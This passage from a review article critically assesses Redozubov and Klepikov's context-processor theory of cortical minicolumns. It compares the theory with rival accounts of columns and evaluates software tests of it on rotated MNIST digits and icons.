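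Lashley's results fit the idea of full copies less well than this suggests. When he removed cortex from rats that had learned a maze, they did worse the more they lost, and which part they lost mattered much less. If every minicolumn held the whole memory, a rat with half of its cortex should have remembered the maze perfectly well. The results fit better with the idea that many neurons each hold a small share of every memory, so that damage weakens every memory a little.

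Redozubov and Klepikov could answer that losing a minicolumn also means losing its context. People with damage to part of a zone would then still know what a cup looks like but recognise it only in some contexts, for instance at certain angles. Doctors could check this prediction, though Redozubov and Klepikov cite no such patient.

Full copies also waste nearly all of the storage space. If a minicolumn can hold 0.6 megabytes, a zone with a million of them could store 600 gigabytes if each held something different, but only 0.6 megabytes if they all held the same thing. The duplication saves time, but a brain that shared one memory among many minicolumns could remember far more.

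*Of Bits and Logic*, another column-based theory of memory, goes to the opposite extreme. It treats each column as a binary unit, so a memory is a pattern of interaction between columns, and no single column could hold a copy of it.

### Keys from the hippocampus

The best-supported part of the theory is the idea that the hippocampus supplies a key for each new memory. Redozubov and Klepikov cite the 1957 report by William Scoville and Brenda Milner on patients who had lost much of the hippocampus on both sides. The best-known patient, Henry Molaison, could hold a conversation but formed almost no lasting memories of new events, although he kept many old ones. One would expect this if the hippocampus helps create memories that other parts of the brain then hold. He could still learn new skills, such as drawing while looking in a mirror, so some kinds of memory evidently need no key.

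Redozubov and Klepikov also point to hippocampal cells that fire when a rat is in a particular place and others that fire at a particular moment during a delay. A pattern of activity in such cells could label a memory with where and when the event happened.

Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna proposed a very similar theory in 1986, in which the hippocampus stores an index of the cortical cells that were active during an event and can later reactivate them. The main difference is that their index points to particular cells, while Redozubov and Klepikov's key spreads across the cortex so that every minicolumn can use it. The studies of patients and rats fit both theories, so they support the idea of a key but not that of full copies.

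### What some of the cited studies found

Redozubov and Klepikov are less careful with two other well-known findings. They argue against the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to only one person. As evidence, they say a neuron that had seemed specific to the actress Jennifer Aniston turned out to respond to everyone from the series *Friends*, and to cats.

Redozubov and Klepikov cite *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), in which Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy. One neuron responded to different pictures of Jennifer Aniston on her own, but hardly or not at all to other people, landmarks, animals or objects. The same group later reported that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, another actress in *Friends*. They too rejected the idea of one cell for each person, because a cell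 that responds to two people out of a small set of pictures probably responds to others outside the set. Redozubov and Klepikov's conclusion is therefore widely accepted, but they make the neuron sound much less selective than it was. The neuron was also in the hippocampus, so the recordings from it provide little evidence about minicolumns.

Redozubov and Klepikov cite *Quantum reinforcement learning during human decision-making* (2020), by Li and colleagues, as confirmation that quantum mechanics plays a role in decisions. Li and colleagues compared two models that use the mathematics of quantum theory with twelve ordinary learning models, using the choices and brain scans of people who played a gambling game. The quantum models did well, but Li and colleagues did not test for a physical quantum effect, and the mathematics of quantum theory can describe people's choices even if no quantum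 process occurs in their neurons.

A few references also seem misplaced. For the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who won a Nobel Prize for their studies of the visual cortex, Redozubov and Klepikov cite a 2013 article by other people about responses to brief stimuli. For the claim that the brain works with meaning as early as the primary visual cortex, they cite a study of a different visual area in monkeys.

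### Four views of what a column does

The context processor competes with several other ideas about columns. A tilted letter "A" shows how they differ.

| View | What one unit does when a tilted "A" appears |
|---|---|
| Feature detector | Responds to a stroke at a certain angle, in an "A" or in anything else |
| Capsule | Responds to an "A", with numbers that describe its tilt |
| Sequence memory | Responds to a stroke, through those of its cells that earlier input has prepared |
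| Context processor | Undoes one particular tilt and responds if the result matches a stored "A" |

The idea of the feature detector goes back to Hubel and Wiesel, who found that some neurons in cats respond to edges at particular angles and that similar neurons are grouped in columns. Redozubov and Klepikov object that the responses turned out to be less clear-cut. This is true, but newer versions of the theory allow for it. In Favorov and Kursun's model, each cell in the upper layers responds to a mixture of all the column's basic features and learns to prefer those that can be predicted from activity in neighbouring columns. After training on photographs, 80 per cent of these cells behaved like the "complex" cells of the visual cortex and 20 per cent like the "simple" ones, which is close to the proportions in the brain.

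Capsules come from artificial neural networks. In *Dynamic routing between capsules* (2017), Sabour, Frosst and Hinton used small groups of artificial neurons, each of which represents one thing or part of a thing. The group's output *u* is a list of numbers that describes properties such as position and angle. A capsule for a part predicts the properties of the whole by multiplying its output by a learned table of weights *W*:

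*û* = *Wu*

If the capsules for an eye and a mouth predict a face in the same position, the capsule for the face becomes active. Redozubov and Klepikov rightly see a resemblance between capsules and context processors, since both transform an input and then check for agreement. But a capsule handles one thing in every position, while a context processor handles everything in one position. This gives capsules an advantage when there are many contexts, because a few numbers can describe any combination of shift, size and angle, whereas Morzhakov and Redozubov's program needed 405 separate contexts for them.

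Hawkins's Hierarchical Temporal Memory is a theory of how the cortex learns sequences and predicts what comes next. Hawkins argues that fewer than a tenth of a neuron's synapses can make it fire, and that most of the others detect situations in which it is likely to fire soon. About 15 of these, active close together, raise the neuron's voltage without making it fire. When the expected input arrives, the prepared neuron fires slightly before its neighbours and stops them from firing.

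In this theory, all the cells of a minicolumn respond to the same input, and which of them fires depends on what came before. A note in a melody can activate the same minicolumns each time but different cells within them. If 20 minicolumns are active and one of ten cells fires in each, there are 10²⁰ ways to represent one note in different contexts. Redozubov and Klepikov's system requires another minicolumn for every context, but it could recognise a known thing in a context where it had never appeared, which a memory for sequences does not do by itself.

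Hawkins has since moved closer to them. In his newer theory, a column about a millimetre square learns complete models of objects by combining touch or visual input from a sensor with the sensor's location on the object. Many columns can therefore have models of the same coffee cup, and they settle on an answer together. Unlike full copies, these models differ, because each column learns from its own part of the sensory input. The Thousand Brains Project is now developing this theory into open-source software. The role of minicolumns remains unsettled. In *Exploring Jeff’s Developing Theory on Minicolumns*, a post on the project's forum, James quotes Hawkins from a video labelled February 2025 as having only a "partial understanding" of what a minicolumn can do.

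Feature detection has the most direct support, because researchers have recorded it in living brains many times. An experiment could also test the context processor directly, though Redozubov and Klepikov do not propose one. A minicolumn that applies one context should respond to many unrelated shapes if they are familiar and appear in that context, but not to an unfamiliar shape in the same place. A feature detector should respond to any shape that contains its feature, familiar or not.

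### The algorithm without the biology

If the claims about the brain are wrong, the algorithm could still work as software, because its rules do not involve neurons. A programmer would not need full copies of the memory, since a million processes can all read one copy. A million copies of a one-gigabyte memory would take up a petabyte.

The program's speed depends on how it searches. If it compared every interpretation with the whole memory, it would have to read a petabyte for each input, which would take more than five minutes at three terabytes a second. With an index, it could look up each interpretation directly, and an ordinary computer can do a million exact lookups in a fraction of a second. Redozubov and Klepikov's system needs approximate matches, which are harder to index, but search engines already find them in very large collections.

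The algorithm would lose the argument that it must be enough for general intelligence because the human brain uses it. Its results would have to show that it is enough, as with any other method. A programmer who no longer had to imitate the cortex could also drop the rule of one processor for each context and describe position, size and angle with a few numbers, as capsules do.

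## Tests in software, later work and reception

Redozubov and Klepikov give no test results, so the evidence that their algorithm works comes from other publications. The oldest is Morzhakov and Redozubov's article of December 2017, which the AGI-20 paper does not cite. Two later programs, from the University of Technology Sydney, are based directly on the AGI-20 paper. All three programs interpret small pictures after a geometric change such as a shift or a rotation.

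### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Researchers normally train a program on up to 60,000 of them and test it on the other 10,000.

Morzhakov and Redozubov first trained a network to compress the 784 brightness values of a picture into 32 numbers, from which it could roughly rebuild the picture. They then trained 405 small networks, one for each combination of shift, size and rotation, to compute the 32 numbers for the picture after that change. The program thus has 405 versions of every digit it receives.

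A set of detectors then searches the versions for useful patterns. Each detector applies the same weights *w* to every version and keeps only its strongest response *h*:

*h* = max over *n* of *f*(*w* · *T*ₙ(*z*))

Here *z* is the compressed picture, *T*ₙ is the network for context *n* and *f* is a simple function. A final layer identifies the digit from the responses of all the detectors. Morzhakov and Redozubov trained the detectors and the final layer on labelled digits and left the compression and the 405 small networks unchanged during this stage.

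Because a detector uses the same weights in every context, it should recognise a pattern even in positions where that pattern did not appear during training. Morzhakov and Redozubov write that this makes it possible to learn from a single example. The smallest training set they tried had 1,000 pictures, or about 100 for each digit, and they compared the result with two convolutional networks.

| Program, trained on 1,000 digits | Score | Mistakes in 10,000 |
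|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 95.3% | 470 |
| Program with 405 contexts | 96.0% | 400 |
| Convolutional network that also received transformed copies | 96.2% | 380 |

Morzhakov and Redozubov recognised that the last row is the fairer comparison, because they had already taught their program what shifted, turned and resized digits look like. The difference of 20 pictures is effectively a tie, since two equally good programs that each make about 400 mistakes would often differ by that much. A standard network trained on transformed copies is much simpler to build.

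Even the tie may overstate how well the context program performed. Morzhakov and Redozubov trained the compression on transformed MNIST pictures, but they do not say whether these came only from the 1,000 training digits. If they used all 60,000, their program had learned what digits generally look like from 59,000 pictures that the convolutional networks never received.

After training on all 60,000 digits, the program scored 99.1 per cent. Morzhakov and Redozubov say that convolutional networks do better, and they suspect that their compression was too imprecise. Redozubov and Klepikov later illustrated this danger with "O" and "Q".

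The program also departs from the theory in how it uses contexts. It selects the best context for each detector separately, so two detectors may respond to differently turned versions of the same digit, and the program does not have to settle on a single interpretation. The final layer receives only the strength of each response, not the context that produced it. The score of 96 per cent therefore measures only how well the program identified the digits, not whether it also identified how they had moved.

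Morzhakov put the code on GitLab under the name ContextNet.

### Learning the rules pixel by pixel

Khurtin and Prasad (2024), in *A Contextual Model for Visual Information Processing*, built a program that comes closer to the AGI-20 paper. It uses no neural networks, stores whole pictures in memory and reports which context it chose.

Redozubov and Klepikov took the formal version of the model from "Holographic Memory", a 2017 book chapter by Redozubov. There, a message consists of separate elements called concepts, and a memory is a message together with its correct interpretation. A context is a consistent set of replacements, each of which turns one element into another. In a picture the elements are pixels, so a context is a list of where each pixel should go.

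The program learns this list by elimination. For each pixel that is on before a change, it records every pixel that is on afterwards, since the original pixel may have moved to any of those positions. Each time the same pixel is on in another example of the change, the program keeps only the recorded positions that are on again afterwards. With enough varied examples, usually only one position remains. To interpret a new picture, the program moves each pixel that is on according to its list and combines the results.

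Khurtin and Prasad taught the program with 242 black-and-white icons. They shifted the icons to imitate the eye's quick movements and turned them to imitate its small rotations. Each pair of pictures came with an exact label for the change, in place of the brain's signal about its own eye movement. The test therefore supports the idea that a learner can work out the rules if it knows which changes belong together. It does not show how well this would work with the less exact signals of a real eye.

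The program then saw each of 16 new pictures from a computer game once, in its normal position, and had to recognise it after changes it had never seen applied to that picture. This directly tests Redozubov and Klepikov's claim about generalisation. When the pictures were only shifted, the program made no mistakes, either on small pictures in 289 positions or on larger ones in 1,089. Some of the pictures it restored had stray pixels, but it still found the right match in memory.

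Rotated pictures were harder for the program to identify. With four angles, it had 4,356 contexts, and it misidentified each of 15 pictures between about 1 and 14 per cent of the time. It misidentified the remaining picture 33 per cent of the time, mostly as a "play" button that it remembered from the training icons, which is an example of a false meaning.

Khurtin and Prasad attribute most of the errors to lost pixels. When a program rotates a picture by 45 degrees on a square grid, some pixels have no matching position and are lost, and no rule can restore them. This explanation fits the results, since the program made no mistakes with shifts, which lose no pixels. The program also made more errors the further a picture was from the centre.

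In another test, the program used eight angles and 8,712 contexts, and had only a horizontal bar to recognise. It chose the wrong context 4.9 per cent of the time, always because it got the horizontal position wrong, often by a single pixel. In 0.2 per cent of cases it found no interpretation that reached the required closeness of 0.7.

The larger limitation is that the rules replace elements one at a time. This is enough for a simple cipher or a moving picture, but not when the right replacement depends on the neighbouring elements. For example, "kick the bucket" cannot be interpreted as "die" by replacing each word separately. A program for language would need a different kind of rule and a different way of learning it. Khurtin and Prasad describe their own program as "only a concept" that is not ready for practical use.

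### From icons to digits and clothes

The strongest evidence for the model so far comes from Khurtin and Prasad (2026), in *Validation of Contextual Model Principles through Rotated Images Interpretation*. Their program learns its contexts by the same kind of elimination, from 180 grey icons, none of them digits, but it replaces the stored pictures with a convolutional network. They trained the network only on upright MNIST digits, then tested the whole program on digits turned by eight angles, from 0 to 157.5 degrees.

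On its own, the network recognised 98.9 per cent of upright digits but only 19.8 per cent of those turned by 90 degrees. With eight contexts, one for each angle, it did as well on upright digits and recognised at least 95.3 per cent at every angle. The lowest scores came at 45 and 135 degrees, where rotation loses the most pixels.

This goes well beyond the triangle in Morzhakov and Redozubov's demonstration, because the rules worked on 10,000 pictures of a kind not used to learn them. But the form of the rules made much of this transfer likely, since a rule that moves each pixel separately moves it the same way whether it belongs to an icon or a digit. It was less certain that 180 icons would be enough to learn clean rules, and the high scores show that they were.

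Khurtin and Prasad also trained a version with 1,800 contexts, which combined the eight angles with 225 shifts. The test digits were not shifted, so the 1,792 extra contexts should not have helped. At 45 and 135 degrees, accuracy fell from 95.3 to 82.0 per cent. At 22.5 degrees, the program did no better than the network without contexts.

The fall would make sense if additional contexts produce more false matches. The program can usually find an angle and shift that make one digit look like another. The convolutional network may make this worse, because Khurtin and Prasad trained it only to tell ten digits apart, and such networks often give confident answers for pictures that are not digits. A better test of whether a picture is familiar might reduce mistakes.

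Khurtin and Prasad add that the program runs slowly with many contexts, and suggest training it only on the transformations it needs. This is sensible for a practical program but hard to combine with a model of general intelligence in which one zone of the cortex is expected to have a million contexts.

They repeated the test on Fashion-MNIST, a harder collection of pictures of clothes and accessories in the same format. The network alone recognised 85.3 per cent of the upright pictures and 10.5 per cent of those turned by 90 degrees, about the same as guessing. Adding the contexts again helped greatly with rotated pictures, but it seems to have lowered the score for upright ones to 76.2 per cent, presumably because the program sometimes chose a wrongly turned version.

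Some features of the tests made them easier than ordinary recognition. Every picture in a test had the same rotation, and the program keeps a winning context for the next picture until another context gives a better interpretation. Evidence from one digit could therefore help the program recognize the next. Khurtin and Prasad also did not turn any pictures upside down, so the tests left out the most difficult case of telling "6" from "9".

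The main weakness of Khurtin and Prasad's comparison is that the network had never seen a rotated picture. Anyone who needed to recognise rotated digits would train the network on rotated copies. Morzhakov and Redozubov did this for a fairer comparison, and their program's advantage disappeared. Khurtin and Prasad report no such test.

Another alternative is the spatial transformer, a network from 2015 that estimates how a picture has been transformed and undoes the change before recognising the picture. It calculates one transformation, whereas a space of contexts tries them all. Morzhakov and Redozubov object that it depends on smooth functions, which may not exist for discrete data, and that it cannot learn new kinds of transformation. Khurtin and Prasad similarly object that it handles only the transformations it was trained on. Neither pair tested their own program against a spatial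 transformer, and their contexts also cover only the changes in their training pictures.

### Redozubov's codes without the context processors

Kashitsyn and Shabanov (2025), in *Discrete approach to machine learning*, write that their research is based mainly on Redozubov's work. They adopt his way of representing information and share his interest in how the cortex arranges it, but their own contributions do not include context processors.

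They represent each concept by a long row of 0s with a few 1s in it. With 128 places and twelve 1s, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ possible codes. A single 1 has no meaning by itself, and similar things should receive similar codes. One of the measures they use for the similarity of two codes *a* and *b* is

*C*(*a*, *b*) = |*a* ∧ *b*| / √(|*a*| · |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the number of 1s in *a*, and |*a* ∧ *b*| is the number of places where both codes have a 1. Two codes with twelve 1s each, nine of them in the same places, have a similarity of 0.75. A measure like this could supply the definition of closeness that Redozubov and Klepikov leave out.

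To describe several concepts together, a program can overlay their codes and keep every 1. It then checks whether the description contains a concept by looking for all of that concept's 1s. This works only while the description has enough 0s. An unrelated code will seem to be present about 0.3 per cent of the time if the program overlays ten random codes of this size, and roughly 15 per cent of the time if it overlays twenty. Kashitsyn and Shabanov developed their own method of merging codes to keep descriptions from filling with 1s.

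Kashitsyn and Shabanov then arrange the codes on a flat map, repeatedly swapping points so that similar codes lie close together. The resulting maps remind them of pinwheels, patterns in the visual cortex of many mammals in which neurons that prefer different angles surround a central point. They cautiously suggest that the cortex may work in a similar way. Redozubov had seen such an arrangement mainly as a way to save resources in the brain and display the codes. Kashitsyn and Shabanov argue that it is necessary, because their program places detectors on the map and uses the detectors' activity to build new codes.

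They dropped two of Redozubov's methods. They had implemented the first, a calculation for finding the centres of activity on the map, but replaced it with a hierarchy of detectors. The second built new codes from random combinations of old ones. They found that it worked but again tended to produce codes with too many or too few 1s to be useful.

Kashitsyn and Shabanov tried their approach on Russian and English word forms and on chemical markers that laboratories use to examine tissue, extending Redozubov's codes beyond pictures. The maps show which items have a similar structure, so these trials do not test whether a program can find meaning by trying many contexts. Kashitsyn and Shabanov leave semantics and a comparative analysis for further research.

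### A small response

Redozubov presented the model in a 2017 chapter and the AGI-20 paper, but much of his writing about it is outside the usual scientific literature, including many articles on Habr, a Russian technology site. He has also presented it in YouTube videos. A three-part article, "Formalization of the meaning", followed in the journal *Ontology of Designing* in 2021. The abstract of Part 1 again bases the case for contexts on a formal model and known facts about the brain.

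Kashitsyn and Shabanov remark that many of Redozubov's concepts have never been properly formalised in scientific articles, which makes their sources hard to trace. They refer readers to his popular articles for a description. Their criticism is significant because they find the ideas useful and have tried to program them. The lack of formal definitions also helps explain why the programs differ so much, since each programmer has had to decide what counts as a match, how a context learns its rules and what form the memory takes.

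In the popular piece *Brain, meaning and the end of the world*, Redozubov introduces research that he expects many readers to consider insane. He describes the accompanying video as a provocation meant to make people curious, not to prove anything.

The AGI-20 paper seems to have attracted little attention. Redozubov's profile page on Underline lists the conference talk as his only presentation and shows nine views, although people may have read the paper without watching the talk. Khurtin and Prasad's two articles are the only published tests that clearly start from the paper, and no neuroscientist or AI researcher appears to have published a critique of it.

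The existing tests are also not fully independent. Redozubov co-authored the first, and Khurtin and Prasad thank him in both their articles for his guidance and help in interpreting the results. They have published their source code, so other researchers could repeat the tests and add the missing comparison with a network trained on rotated pictures.
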